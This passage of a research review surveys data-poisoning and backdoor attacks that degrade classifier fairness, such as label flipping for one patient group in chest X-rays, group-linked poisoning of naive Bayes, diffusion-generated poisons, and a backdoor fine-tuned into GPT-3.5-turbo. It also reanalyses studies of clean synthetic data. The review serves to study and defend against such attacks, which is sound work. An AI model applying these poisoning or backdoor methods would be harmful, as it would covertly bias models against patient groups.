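Other studies attacked classifiers trained to be fair. According to *Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026), Chang and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker can manipulate fair learning algorithms by choosing samples. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that leaves a fair learner with either poor accuracy or poor fairness. *Towards Poisoning Fair Representations* (2023) extends the idea to deep networks that learn to hide group membership. In this attack, the attacker knows the whole model and alters a few training samples but not their labels.

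Accuracy often fell as well. In *BadFair*, Xue, Lou and Zheng (2024) cite a 2022 attack by Van and colleagues as an example of fairness attacks that reduce accuracy by more than 10%. They add that most earlier attacks need the group as an explicit input to the classifier. That suits tables with a column for sex or age, but photographs have no such column.

### Chan and Tong's attack

Chan and Tong's attack aims for the extreme case, in which the prediction simply equals group membership. They first prove that this is possible for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats all features as independent once the label is known. For a person in group s with features x₁ to x_K, it gives each possible label y the score

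$$P(Y=y)\; P(S=s \mid Y=y)\; \prod_{i=1}^{K} P(X_i=x_i \mid Y=y)$$

and predicts the label with the higher score. Suppose the attacker adds records whose label always equals the group (1 for group 1, 0 for group 0), with random values for all other features, and keeps the two labels equally common. The first factor is then the same for both labels. The last factor becomes the same too, because random features reveal nothing about the label. The middle factor increasingly favours the label that matches the group, and eventually it decides every prediction.

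The theorem holds as the number of added records goes to infinity, but a realistic attack can be far from that limit. For example, a dataset might have 800 clean records, with 200 for each combination of sex and label, and a feature that appears in 80% of the positive records and 20% of the negative ones. In the clean data, sex carries no weight and the feature shifts the odds by 4 to 1. If the attacker adds 800 poisoned records, sex shifts the odds by 3 to 1 and the feature by only 1.9 to 1. Sex then outweighs one such feature, but three features that agree still outweigh sex, at 6.4 to 1. The attacker would need about 1,260 poisoned records for sex to outweigh all three. With only 80 poisoned records, sex would shift the odds by 1.2 to 1.

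The practical version needs fewer records because it uses real records instead of random features. It picks records that a stand-in model does not yet classify by group and gives them the label that matches their group. Chan and Tong build 100 candidate sets of poison and keep the one with the best balance of unfairness and accuracy on held-out data. They leave the case where the stand-in differs from the victim's model to future work, so the attack may work less well than reported when the attacker has to guess the victim's model.

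They tested the attack on three public datasets, with groups defined by sex: 800 German credit records, 1,500 records of drug use and 5,771 records from COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending. The table gives the change in accuracy and in the demographic parity gap when the attacker adds as many records as the clean set contains (α = 0.5).

| Classifier | Credit: accuracy | Credit: gap | Drug use: accuracy | Drug use: gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap |
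|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −0.410 | +0.273 | −0.405 | +0.776 | −0.419 | +0.776 |
| Logistic regression | −0.235 | +0.782 | −0.244 | +0.787 | −0.281 | +0.768 |
| Decision tree | −0.215 | +0.637 | −0.205 | +0.575 | −0.306 | +0.775 |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.185 | +0.152 | −0.249 | +0.672 | −0.044 | +0.114 |

The equalized odds gap also widened in all twelve cases, by 0.16 to 0.83, and reached its maximum of 1 in four of them. The earlier attacks in the comparison never produced a gap of 1 and had almost no effect on decision trees.

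At this dose, the new attack lowered accuracy by 0.27 on average, and by about 0.41 for naive Bayes on every dataset. These figures do not support Chan and Tong's description of the loss as comparable to that of other attacks or only slightly worse. On COMPAS with logistic regression, one version of an earlier attack by Mehrabi and colleagues widened the gap by 0.608 and lowered accuracy by 0.134. That is about four fifths of the new attack's effect on the gap, with about half the loss in accuracy.

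Some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If predictions equal group membership, accuracy is the share of people whose label matches their group. Calculated from the published group sizes and label rates, that share is 61% for the credit data, 59% for drug use and 51% for COMPAS. Giving everyone in the credit data the more common label would be more accurate, at 70%.

The sharer's attack on CelebA faces reduced accuracy much less, relative to the gap it produced, than Chan and Tong's attack did. With the DDPM generator, it widened the gap by about 0.3 and lowered accuracy by less than 4%, whereas Chan and Tong's attack lowered accuracy by 0.27 on average for a gap of 0.59. The labels probably explain much of the difference, because the sharer's are all correct, while Chan and Tong's attack relabels records against the evidence.

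### What carries over to images

All of this evidence comes from tabular data, where the classifier receives the person's sex as an input, whereas an image classifier has to infer it. The theorem also does not apply directly to image classification, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent and a modern network is not a naive Bayes classifier.

As in the sharer's attack, the label gap equals α when the clean data are balanced, so adding 40 poisoned photographs to 400 clean ones produces a gap of 0.09. Whether this gap leads to biased predictions depends on how well the network can recognise the group.

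Medical images often reveal a patient's sex and age. In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) used the numerical summaries (embeddings) that a pretrained model produces from chest CT scans. A simple linear classifier could identify a patient's sex from these embeddings with 99.4% accuracy and estimate age to within 2.7 years on average.

They then flipped between none and all of the lung cancer labels for one sex in the training data. The difference in true positive rate between men and women rose with the share of flipped labels until it was close to 1. When they first removed most of the information about sex and age from the embeddings, the same attack never produced a difference above 0.046. This is good evidence that the attack depends on group information in the embeddings. The highest shares of flipped labels are unrealistic, though, because anyone who reviewed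 the records would notice that every label for one sex was wrong.

### Mislabelling one group of patients

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues, 2024) is the closest match to a fairness attack on a clinic. The researchers trained a network to detect signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays, using about 18,500 images from a public dataset. In each experiment, they changed 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of one patient group's positive labels to "no finding". They repeated this for 17 groups defined by sex, age or both, and left the test images untouched.

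The targeted group's false negative rate (the fraction of ill patients whom the network misses) rose while overall performance hardly changed. Patients aged 20 or younger were the most vulnerable age group. Their false negative rate was still 4 percentage points below the rate for all patients when half of their positive labels were flipped, but 5 points above it when three quarters were flipped. This group made up 6% of the training images, so even flipping all of its positive labels would have changed fewer than 6% of the training labels.

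Somewhere between the two doses, the network misses the same fraction of young patients as of everyone else. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that an attacker who stopped at this crossing point would have harmed young patients considerably, yet a comparison between groups would show no difference. A small gap is therefore reassuring only if the developer knows how large it would have been without the poison. Fairness loss would show the harm, but a clinic has no unpoisoned model from which to compute it.

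Each group's vulnerability score is the slope of a curve fitted to the difference between the group's error rate and the overall rate as the flip rate rose. The score was 3.91 for women, 3.59 for men, 3.85 for patients aged 20 or younger, and 0.94 for those aged 40 to 60. When the attack targeted women, women scored 3.91 and men exactly −3.91, although the two groups differ in size. This suggests that the score depends more on how consistently a group does worse than average than on how much worse it does, so it can't be converted into a number of missed patients.

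Smaller groups may well be easier to harm, which matters when data are scarce, but the study by Kulkarni and colleagues doesn't settle this. They tried three versions of the score. Two correlated strongly with group size (−0.87 and −0.89 for false negatives), with smaller groups more vulnerable. The third, which they adopted for the main results, showed no significant relationship (0.34, p = 0.18). They preferred it because it also identifies groups that the attack harms by accident. For example, targeting patients aged 60 to 80 also harmed those aged 40 to 60.

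The networks were still biased on X-rays from two other collections of about 190,000 and 230,000 images, where the attack on women scored 3.18 and 3.12. The bias against young patients disappeared because the two collections include hardly any. A clinic could likewise miss the harm if it borrows an outside test set with few patients from the affected group.

### Why the group must be visible

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, tested how the effect of mislabelling a group depends on whether the network can recognise that group. They simulated systematic labelling errors rather than an attack, but the change to the data is the same. The network classified breast tissue in mammograms as dense or not dense. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of the two dense categories as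 not dense.

Images were grouped by scanner manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly. The smallest group, Fujifilm, supplied 2.7% of the images. Relabelling this group changed roughly 400 of the 115,000 training images, or 0.35%.

| Scanner | True positive rate, clean labels | After mislabelling Fujifilm | False positive rate, clean labels | After mislabelling Fujifilm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
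| Fujifilm | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.069 | 0.013 |
| GE | 0.914 | 0.907 | 0.170 | 0.158 |
| Hologic | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.100 | 0.106 |

Fujifilm's true positive rate fell by 17 percentage points. The overall rate, weighted by the number of dense images, fell by about 0.6 points, which few developers would notice. The equalized odds gap rose from 0.10 to 0.16.

Stanley and colleagues then repeated the experiment with groups assigned at random, which a network cannot tell apart. Mislabelling one of three such groups barely changed the true positive rate of any group (it fell from 0.916 to 0.910 in the mislabelled group). The network could not connect the wrong labels to a group, so it treated them as noise across the whole dataset. Stanley and colleagues note that some real demographic groups are easier to recognise than others. A network can recognise self-reported race almost perfectly in chest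 X-rays, but sex is harder to recognise in photographs of the retina.

The results also depended on the validation set, which the researchers used to choose the threshold between "dense" and "not dense". When they mislabelled the largest group, Hologic, its true positive rate was 0.898 with a correctly labelled validation set and 0.518 with one that contained the same errors. A clinic that sets aside part of a poisoned dataset for validation will have the same errors in both sets. A few hundred images with trusted labels may be too few to train a classifier, but using them for validation could limit the damage.

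### Small groups in photographs of faces

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) uses the smallest image set among the studies that report harm by group. Its classifier predicts sex from a photograph and is trained on 7,000 images from UTKFace, a face collection labelled by age, sex and race. The attacker adds images of people from one small group, labelled with the wrong sex, and never sees the training data.

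In one version the researchers sorted the faces into 100 clusters of similar images and attacked them one at a time. A network with 96.3% accuracy lost an average of 38.5 percentage points on the five worst-affected clusters and 2.9 points on everyone else. The attacks added an average of 38 images, about 0.5% of the training set. With 19 images the loss was still 24.4 points. These figures overstate the typical harm because the researchers picked the worst five clusters after seeing the results. For the worst ten, the average loss with the larger number of images was 32.9 points.

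In another version they defined groups by race and age together, and retrained only the last layer of the network. The five worst-affected groups lost 14 points of accuracy on average when the attacker added as many images as the group already had. Accuracy fell most for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60, from 100% to 60%. The loss was exactly 40 points at all three doses, so the test set probably contained only a few such people. Accuracy for White people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15 points.

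Full retraining made the network more accurate but also more vulnerable. In the cluster attack, the worst five lost 13.2 points when only the last layer was retrained and 38.5 when the whole network was. The researchers suggest that larger models may learn more rules specific to small groups. Whether a stronger classifier would have resisted the CelebA attack better remains an open question, but the stronger network did worse with mislabelled images.

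Xue and colleagues report that the attack succeeded only about 26% of the time on text, even at a poisoning ratio of 50%. Their own attack, also on text, is a backdoor that harms only one group. The model is accurate and treats groups alike unless the trigger is present, in which case it misclassifies the targeted group more than 85% of the time on average.

Ordinary backdoors seem to affect groups about equally. In one of Xue and colleagues' tests, the difference in accuracy between groups was below 0.2%. *FIDA* (2026) tests a backdoor on face images, reports results separately for the five race groups in UTKFace, and finds that the effects are not completely uniform. Its triggers include glasses, lip colour and facial hair, so some people may trigger the backdoor by accident. If such features are more common in one group, this would happen to that group more often, but the experiments do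 not measure this.

### Poison made by a diffusion model

Attackers can also use generators to make the poison. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) steered a diffusion model towards images that look normal and carry the correct label but still push a classifier towards a chosen mistake. They then refined these images with existing attacks. They trained the classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

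| Attack | Poisoned images | Best earlier method | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassify one chosen image | 25 (0.05%) | 0% | 30% |
| Misclassify one chosen image | 50 (0.1%) | 20% | 70% |
| Backdoor | 25 (0.05%) | 13% | 35% |
| Backdoor | 50 (0.1%) | 29% | 48% |

On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, 50 poisoned images (0.004%) made the classifier mislabel the chosen image in 40% to 50% of attempts, depending on how much the attacker could alter each image. The success rates for single images are mostly multiples of 10%, so each may be based on only about ten attempts. The backdoor results are more reliable.

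A person checking the training set would probably not catch the images. Annotators sorted 500 of the generated images into the right class 96.8% of the time, compared with 93% for natural images, though they saw the generated images before the final refinement. The attack was less effective when the victim used a different type of network from the one the attacker had prepared for. With 50 images, the backdoor succeeded 21% of the time on average across three other networks.

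The attacker also needs a diffusion model trained on most or all of the victim's data, or on similar data. A hospital that shares a generator with the clinic would have one, but an outsider might not. Souri and colleagues did not measure effects on demographic groups. Their attack on single images could target one patient, and a comparison between groups would not detect that.

### Number or share in image training

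It would be useful to know whether 50 such images would do more harm among 500 clean ones than among 50,000, but the clearest evidence still comes from Souly and colleagues' experiments on language models. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, the backdoor passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned samples at every clean-set size they tested. Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 clean samples, lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90.

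Image studies tend to vary the poison and keep the clean set the same. *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023) trains a classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 500 images in each of 100 classes. With a small patch as the trigger, the attack succeeded 8% of the time with one randomly chosen poisoned image per class, 51% with three and 65% with five. With a faint overlaid picture as the trigger, it succeeded 38% of the time with one image per class and 81% with five. The total was about 100 to 500 poisoned images, as many as a clinic's whole collection.

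### Learning from a handful of images

Training data are scarcest in few-shot learning in its usual sense, where a model pretrained on other data adapts to new classes from one to five labelled images each. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested six well-known backdoor attacks on a task with five classes and five images per class in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*. Poisoning one image in each class gives α = 0.2.

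None of the six attacks achieved a high success rate while keeping accuracy on clean images. The model learned only the genuine features when there was little poison, and adding more made it learn the trigger but lose the genuine features. The poison was also easy to see, since a wrong label or a strange patch stands out among 25 images.

Liu and colleagues then designed an attack that works in this setting. It makes imperceptible changes to all 25 images and never shows the trigger during training. They report high success with little loss of accuracy across several types of few-shot learner. But the attacker must control every training image and know which pretrained model the victim will use. Few-shot learners may therefore resist an outsider who adds a few images but still be vulnerable to a supplier who provides the whole set.

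*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) makes the more demanding assumption that the attacker can change the image or label of a fixed number of training samples in any way. In a training set of 25, one sample is 4% of the data.

### Combinations that nobody has tested

The table lists the main direct-poisoning experiments by the size of the clean training set, and whether they report results for separate groups.

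| Study | Data | Clean training samples | Results by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Photographs | 25 | No |
| Chan and Tong | Tables | 800 to 5,771 | Sex |
| *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* | Faces | 7,000 | Race and age |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | Chest X-rays | About 18,500 | Sex and age |
| Souri and colleagues | Photographs | 50,000 and more | No |
| Zheng and colleagues | CT scans | 52,696 | Sex |
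| Stanley and colleagues | Mammograms | About 115,000 | Scanner |

No experiment here measures demographic gaps after poisoning a training set as small as the clinic's, which has a few hundred images. The face and X-ray studies come closest because some of their groups are that small, but their classifiers also learn the task from thousands of images of other people, which the clinic's classifier would not have. It might make more errors that an attacker could redirect, or it might fail to learn the group, as the few-shot learners failed to learn the trigger.

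The studies that report results by group also don't use generated images. Xiang and colleagues combined small sets of poisoned real images with generated ones, but measured only accuracy and backdoor success. An attacker who mislabelled images of a few dozen minority patients in such a set would affect the classifier both directly and through any generator that the clinic fine-tuned on those images.

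## Experiments with synthetic images that nobody poisoned

Generated images can lower a classifier's accuracy or widen its gaps between groups without any attack. Before attributing such a change to a poisoned generator, a researcher has to know the effect of a clean one at the same mix of real and synthetic images. Several studies have varied this mix without an attack. Some found serious harm, while others found none or even a benefit, and much of the disagreement comes from how they built the mixture.

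### Synthetic scans that took the place of real ones

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Poisoning Attacks*, call synthetic brain scans a form of poisoning, although nobody tampered with them. They trained a U-Net, a type of network that outlines structures in medical images, to mark brain tumours on MRI scans. They used real scans of 150 patients and 150 synthetic scans from a GAN trained on 660 pairs of CT and MRI scans. The main measure was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match).

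The table gives results on real test scans, with standard deviations for Dice. The last column is calculated from the 150 real and 150 synthetic scans available.

| Synthetic share | Dice | Pixel accuracy | Sensitivity | Real scans available, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8939 ± 0.1243 | 0.9983 | 0.9136 | 150 |
| 16.67% | 0.8650 ± 0.2072 | 0.9638 | 0.8790 | 150 |
| 33.33% | 0.8937 ± 0.0722 | 0.9981 | 0.9191 | 150 |
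| 50% | 0.8572 ± 0.1580 | 0.9979 | 0.9292 | 150 |
| 66.67% | 0.8146 ± 0.2457 | 0.9978 | 0.8328 | 75 |
| 83.33% | 0.7474 ± 0.2650 | 0.9967 | 0.7577 | 30 |

The number of real scans must have fallen as the synthetic share rose. With only 150 synthetic scans, a training set that is 83.33% synthetic can hold at most 30 real ones, and the test scans also had to come from the original 150. The two largest falls in Dice occur where real scans must have become scarcer. A U-Net trained on only 30 real scans would probably also do worse than one trained on 120 or so, but Li and colleagues did not run that comparison. Their experiment therefore cannot separate the harm of adding synthetic scans from the harm of losing real ones.

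Pixel accuracy barely changed because a tumour fills so little of a scan that a network marking no tumour at all would still label nearly every pixel correctly. The exception was at a synthetic share of 16.67%, where accuracy was 0.9638 with a standard deviation of 0.1854. This looks like a failure on a single scan, because a test set of about 30 scans would give roughly those figures if the network mislabelled almost every pixel in one scan and almost none in the others. Without that scan, Dice would return to about 0.89, the same as with no synthetic data.

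If the test set had about 30 scans, the fall at 83.33% is about 2.7 standard errors and is unlikely to be chance, but the fall at 50% is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The paper does not explain how the synthetic scans, which the GAN made from CT images, got their tumour outlines. Badly fitting outlines would act like wrong labels.

A larger study of leukaemia found almost no harm from replacing real training images with synthetic ones. Eckardt, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples in developing acute myeloid leukemia microscopy classification models*, used one microscope image each from 1,251 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), 51 with a rare subtype called APL, and 236 healthy donors. They trained a GAN on these images, then replaced the classifier's real training images with synthetic ones in steps of 10%,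 keeping the total number of images the same. The table shows accuracy on real patients at some of these steps.

| Real share | AML or donor | APL or donor | AML or APL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| 50% | 97.9% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| 30% | 97.8% | 86.2% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 99.3% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| 0% | 97.2% | 91.3% | 97.7% |

The fall to 86.2% is probably a poor training run, since accuracy recovered to 94.2% when 20% of the images were real. With no real images, however, the classifier for APL found only 85% of the positive cases, compared with 93% when all the images were real. High accuracy is easy to reach in the last column, because AML patients outnumber APL patients by 25 to 1 and a classifier that always answered "AML" would be right 96% of the time. The AUROC is a better measure there. It is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above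 a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking), and it fell from 0.992 to 0.965.

The results were stable because the GAN had learned from the full set of patients. When Eckardt and colleagues removed real images from the classifier's training set, much of the information in them remained available through the generator. This resembles a clinic borrowing a generator from a large hospital, but it does not show what a clinic could do with a generator trained on its own few images. The GAN also seems to have learned from patients who later appeared in the test set, which would make the synthetic images look more useful than they are.

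They then kept all the real images and added synthetic ones. Adding 250 per class raised accuracy on APL versus donors from 94.2% to 97.0%. But real images alone had given 97.2% on the same task in the replacement experiment, so the gain is no larger than the difference between the two baselines.

### Adding images to a fixed real set

Keeping the same real images and changing only the number of synthetic ones avoids the confound in the brain-scan study. *GenDataAgent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this with photographs of pets, birds and flowers, using about 100, 30 and 20 real training images per class, respectively. The table shows accuracy for Real-Fake, an earlier method that adapts Stable Diffusion to the real images and then generates a fixed synthetic set.

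| Real to synthetic | Real share | Pets | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 100% | 93.6% | 83.1% | 87.4% |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 94.2% | 83.1% | 89.0% |
| 1 to 2 | 33% | 93.6% | 82.4% | 88.8% |
| 1 to 5 | 17% | 93.3% | 80.7% | 88.3% |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 93.3% | 78.4% | 87.7% |

Clean synthetic images can therefore hurt accuracy even when all the real images are kept. On birds, where neighbouring species differ in small details, adding ten synthetic images per real one lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. Some of that drop may be noise, because the accuracy at 1 to 1 had a standard deviation of 2.25 points over three runs. On flowers, the set with the fewest real images per class, every ratio gave higher accuracy than real images alone, though the advantage shrank from 1.6 points to 0.3. The pattern roughly fits the U-shaped error curve described in the theory of dilution.

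The choice of synthetic images matters as much as their number. During training, GenDataAgent generates images modelled on the real ones that are hardest for the classifier, and discards likely outliers. With one synthetic image for every ten real ones, it reached 94.3% accuracy on pets, 84.1% on birds and 90.2% on flowers. These results were better than Real-Fake's at any ratio in the table.

The paper also reports improved "fairness" between types of object, measured as the accuracy on the worst class divided by the accuracy on the best, so 1 is ideal. On birds this ratio was 0.13 with real images only, 0.00 with Real-Fake and 0.25 with GenDataAgent. A value of 0.00 means that the classifier got every test image of at least one species wrong. The result doesn't directly measure fairness between demographic groups, but it shows that clean generated images can leave overall accuracy unchanged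 (83.1% in both cases) and still ruin performance on a small class.

### Faces balanced by ethnic group

In *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness*, Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues (2024) tested demographic groups directly, using face recognition. Their network decides whether two photographs show the same person. The real training set had 5,000 people, 1,250 from each of four groups (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian), with about 42 photographs per person. The researchers added 5,000 synthetic people, balanced in the same way, from one of three generators: GANControl (a GAN), DCFace or IDiff-Face (both diffusion models). For comparison, they also trained on 10,000 real people.

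In every row of the table, accuracy was lowest for African faces and highest for Caucasian faces. The test used 12,000 pairs of photographs per group.

| Training set | African | Caucasian | Average of four groups | Standard deviation | Highest error ÷ lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 real | 68.1% | 75.4% | 72.4% | 2.83 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 real | 72.7% | 79.4% | 76.8% | 2.72 | 1.32 |
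| 5,000 real + GANControl | 73.1% | 79.7% | 76.6% | 2.41 | 1.33 |
| 5,000 real + DCFace | 78.6% | 86.4% | 82.1% | 3.06 | 1.57 |
| 5,000 real + IDiff-Face | 79.5% | 85.8% | 82.8% | 2.33 | 1.45 |
| 5,000 DCFace only | 70.0% | 82.2% | 76.2% | 4.45 | 1.69 |
| 5,000 IDiff-Face only | 72.0% | 81.2% | 77.0% | 3.32 | 1.49 |

The last column is recalculated from the group accuracies. Atzori and colleagues define their "skewed error ratio" as the highest error rate divided by the lowest, but their published values, all between 1.07 and 1.17 in this experiment, match a ratio of accuracies instead, which makes the differences between training sets look much smaller than they are.

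Whether the synthetic faces made recognition fairer depends on the measure. According to the paper's abstract, fairness scores stayed the same or worsened in nearly all combined datasets. That is true of the error ratio, which hardly changed with GANControl and rose with both diffusion models. But the standard deviation improved for two of the three generators, and worst-group accuracy improved for all three, by nearly 7 percentage points with IDiff-Face compared with training on 10,000 real people. Accuracy rose for every group, but the error rate fell by 31% for Caucasian faces and by only 25% for African faces.

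Clean DCFace images, with equal numbers in each group, raised the error ratio from 1.32 to 1.57. If an attacker had supplied these images, the rise would have looked like successful fairness poisoning.

### Chest X-rays

Studies of chest X-rays report better results for fairness. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, adapted Stable Diffusion to 66,760 real X-rays from one Boston hospital and generated 565,154 synthetic ones. For each real radiology report, they requested an image for each of the eight combinations of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. Automatic checks then discarded images that did not match the request. The table compares the AUROC of a classifier trained on the real images with that of one trained on real and synthetic images together.

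| Test set | Real only | Real and synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Boston hospital (same source as training data) | 0.772 | 0.770 |
| CheXpert | 0.700 | 0.730 |
| NIH | 0.661 | 0.696 |
| PadChest | 0.721 | 0.753 |
| VinDr | 0.641 | 0.641 |

Training on a mixture of real and synthetic images made no difference at the hospital that supplied the training data but helped on three of the four outside collections. The gains levelled off at about 300,000 synthetic images, or roughly five for each real one.

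Moroianu and colleagues assessed fairness by measuring underdiagnosis, or reporting "no finding" for a patient who has one. With real images only, the underdiagnosis rates of the best and worst groups defined by sex and age differed by 0.614 at the Boston hospital. They narrowed this gap to 0.519 by training on real and synthetic images in separate stages, and narrowed it further by pooling the two. Training on synthetic images alone narrowed it the most, but slightly lowered AUROC (to 0.756 at the Boston hospital).

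The design of the synthetic set probably accounts for much of this. Each report produced an image request for every combination of sex and race, so each diagnosis was about equally common in each of those groups. Real images made up 10.6% of the mixture, so by the dilution formula any label gap between those groups in the real data would shrink to about a tenth of its size. In the same way, images from a poisoned generator could introduce a label gap into a clinic's balanced data.

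Even so, the synthetic set was not perfectly balanced. The automatic checks discarded 9.4% of requests, nearly all because the apparent race was wrong. The final set had about 98,000 images of Asian patients and about 156,000 of each other group. The generator had trained on only 2,452 real images of Asian patients.

Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claims, in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*. They adapted Stable Diffusion to a large Stanford collection and generated about 84,000 images, 6,000 for each disease label. As the synthetic proportion rose from 0% to 100%, one network's AUROC rose from 0.911 to 0.932. The gap between sexes fell from 0.030 to 0.003, between racial groups from 0.062 to 0.010, and between age groups from 0.058 to 0.008.

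These results need caution because the same type of network never scores above 0.858 on real X-rays elsewhere in the paper, so the test images in this experiment may have been easier or of a different kind. The main fairness comparison is between the two networks trained with synthetic data and five other published models, which differ in design as well as in training data. It is also unclear whether "100%" means training on synthetic images alone or adding the whole synthetic set to the real one. The discussion ranks mixed training above synthetic-only training, which suggests the second meaning. Only about 10% of the synthetic images carried demographic labels, so the equal numbers of images for each disease may have mattered more than any balance between demographic groups.

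### Bias over successive generations

A small bias in clean synthetic data could grow if each new generator learned from the output of the last. Research on model collapse examines how this feedback loop affects overall quality. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on subgroups in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*. In each round they trained a new generator on the current dataset, added its output to the original images, and trained classifiers on the result. They limited the dataset's size by keeping synthetic images from at most three rounds.

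Bias did not grow steadily in any of the three settings. On handwritten digits painted in three colours, accuracy mostly rose over ten rounds and the gaps between colours stayed about the same or narrowed, even when the original dataset linked colours unevenly to digits. Accuracy on the worst subgroups varied more and depended on the classifier. With VGG-19 it rose when the original colours were balanced and fell when they were not, while AlexNet showed the reverse.

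On small photographs grouped into 20 broad classes of five subclasses each, accuracy fell, by up to 20% for the smallest network. But the differences in true positive rate between subclasses narrowed for networks trained from scratch. This is a weak kind of fairness, because a classifier can equalise its true positive rates by getting worse at the subclasses it used to recognise well. Networks pretrained on ImageNet started out more accurate but deteriorated faster, and more of them also became less fair. In the third setting, which used photographs whose backgrounds indicate the object, accuracy mostly fell over the rounds, while the classifiers grew less reliant on the background.

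Zhang and colleagues offer a conjecture to explain the variety. In simplified notation, the bias B after round t + 1 is

$$B_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\bigl(1 + a + b(1-q_t) + c\,u_t\bigr)\,B_t$$

Here γ is the classifier's ability to resist bias, q is the quality of the generated images, u is how far the generator favours common kinds of image, and a, b and c are constants, of which a reflects biases in the dataset. Bias grows if the product of the two brackets exceeds 1. With γ = 0.10, bias would fall by about 10% over ten rounds if the second bracket were 1.10, but rise by 41% if it were 1.15. Small differences between datasets could therefore determine whether bias grows or shrinks.

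The formula is untested because nobody measured its terms. It also implies that an unbiased model never becomes biased, but mixing two unbiased sources in different proportions can create a gap, as shown earlier. The subgroups in these experiments were colours and subclasses of objects, so the results apply to demographic groups only by analogy.

### Why the results disagree

Some studies replaced real images with synthetic ones, while others added synthetic images and kept all the real ones. When 17% of the training images were real, the brain-scan network had at most 30 real scans, while the pet classifier still had all 3,680 of its real photographs. The network's Dice score fell by 0.15, and the classifier's accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but the percentage of real images is a poor guide to the expected harm unless the number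 of real images is also reported.

The benefit of synthetic images also depends on the generator's training data. A generator trained only on the developer's own data adds no new information about future patients. Kulynych and colleagues cite recent studies in which such generators did about as well as simple methods such as repeating the rare cases, or at most modestly better. As an example of success, they cite a study by Ktena and colleagues, whose generators learned from outside collections, including unlabelled images from the hospitals where the classifier would be used. The classifiers became more consistent across demographic groups.

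The Boston experiment need not contradict this, although all the X-rays used to train its generator came from one hospital and the benefits appeared elsewhere. The generator, Stable Diffusion, had already been trained on other images, and the researchers added information by deciding that race and sex should not predict disease. Kulynych and colleagues count such domain knowledge as a possible outside source of information. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from that decision and how much from the variety of the images.

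"Balanced" also meant different things in the two studies. The face study equalised the number of people in each group, while the Boston study also equalised the diagnoses within each group. Only the second kind of balancing reduces a label gap. Equal numbers do not guarantee equal variety. Before balancing, 8,290 of the 10,000 people in the DCFace set were Caucasian and 252 were African, and one of DCFace's two models was trained on a collection that was 63% Caucasian. The researchers made the missing African faces with the same generator, which had probably seen few African faces in training.

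A developer can misjudge clean synthetic data by testing in the wrong place. Testing only at the Boston hospital would have suggested that 565,000 synthetic images were useless. Kulynych and colleagues point out that developers often turn to synthetic data when they lack data from the target population, and without that population's data they cannot tell whether the synthetic data helped.

### The comparison a poisoning study needs

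A fair test of a poisoned generator needs three training sets with the same real images. One has only those images, one adds synthetic images from a clean generator, and one adds the same number from the poisoned generator. In this invented example, a clinic has 400 real photographs and adds 1,600 synthetic ones, with the following results.

| Training set | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
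| 400 real | 78% | 0.05 |
| 400 real + 1,600 from a clean generator | 83% | 0.08 |
| 400 real + 1,600 from a poisoned generator | 82% | 0.24 |

The clinic would see only the first and last rows, between which accuracy rises by 4 points, so the generator would appear to be a success. The middle row shows that the synthetic images alone widened the gap by 0.03, while the poison widened it by another 0.16 and lowered accuracy by 1 point. Without that row, a researcher would attribute the full 0.19 to the poison.

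Comparing poisoned synthetic images with real images alone exaggerates the effect of the poison when clean synthetic images do harm, as on the bird photographs, and understates it when they help. On CheXpert, clean synthetic images raised the AUROC from 0.700 to 0.730, so a poison that lowered it by 0.030 would have returned it to the 0.700 reached with real images alone.

The two generators should have the same design and training set size, and should differ only in the poisoned records. Each should be trained more than once, because the GANs in the work on associative poisoning varied so much between training runs that two generators could differ as much by chance as from the poisoning. Test patients must be left out of the generator's training data as well as the classifier's.

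To study how the share of real images affects a model, researchers can hold the number of real images constant and vary the number of synthetic ones. If they hold the total constant instead, they also need a result from training on only the real images at each step. For the brain scans, that would have meant training the U-Net on just the remaining 30 or fewer real scans.

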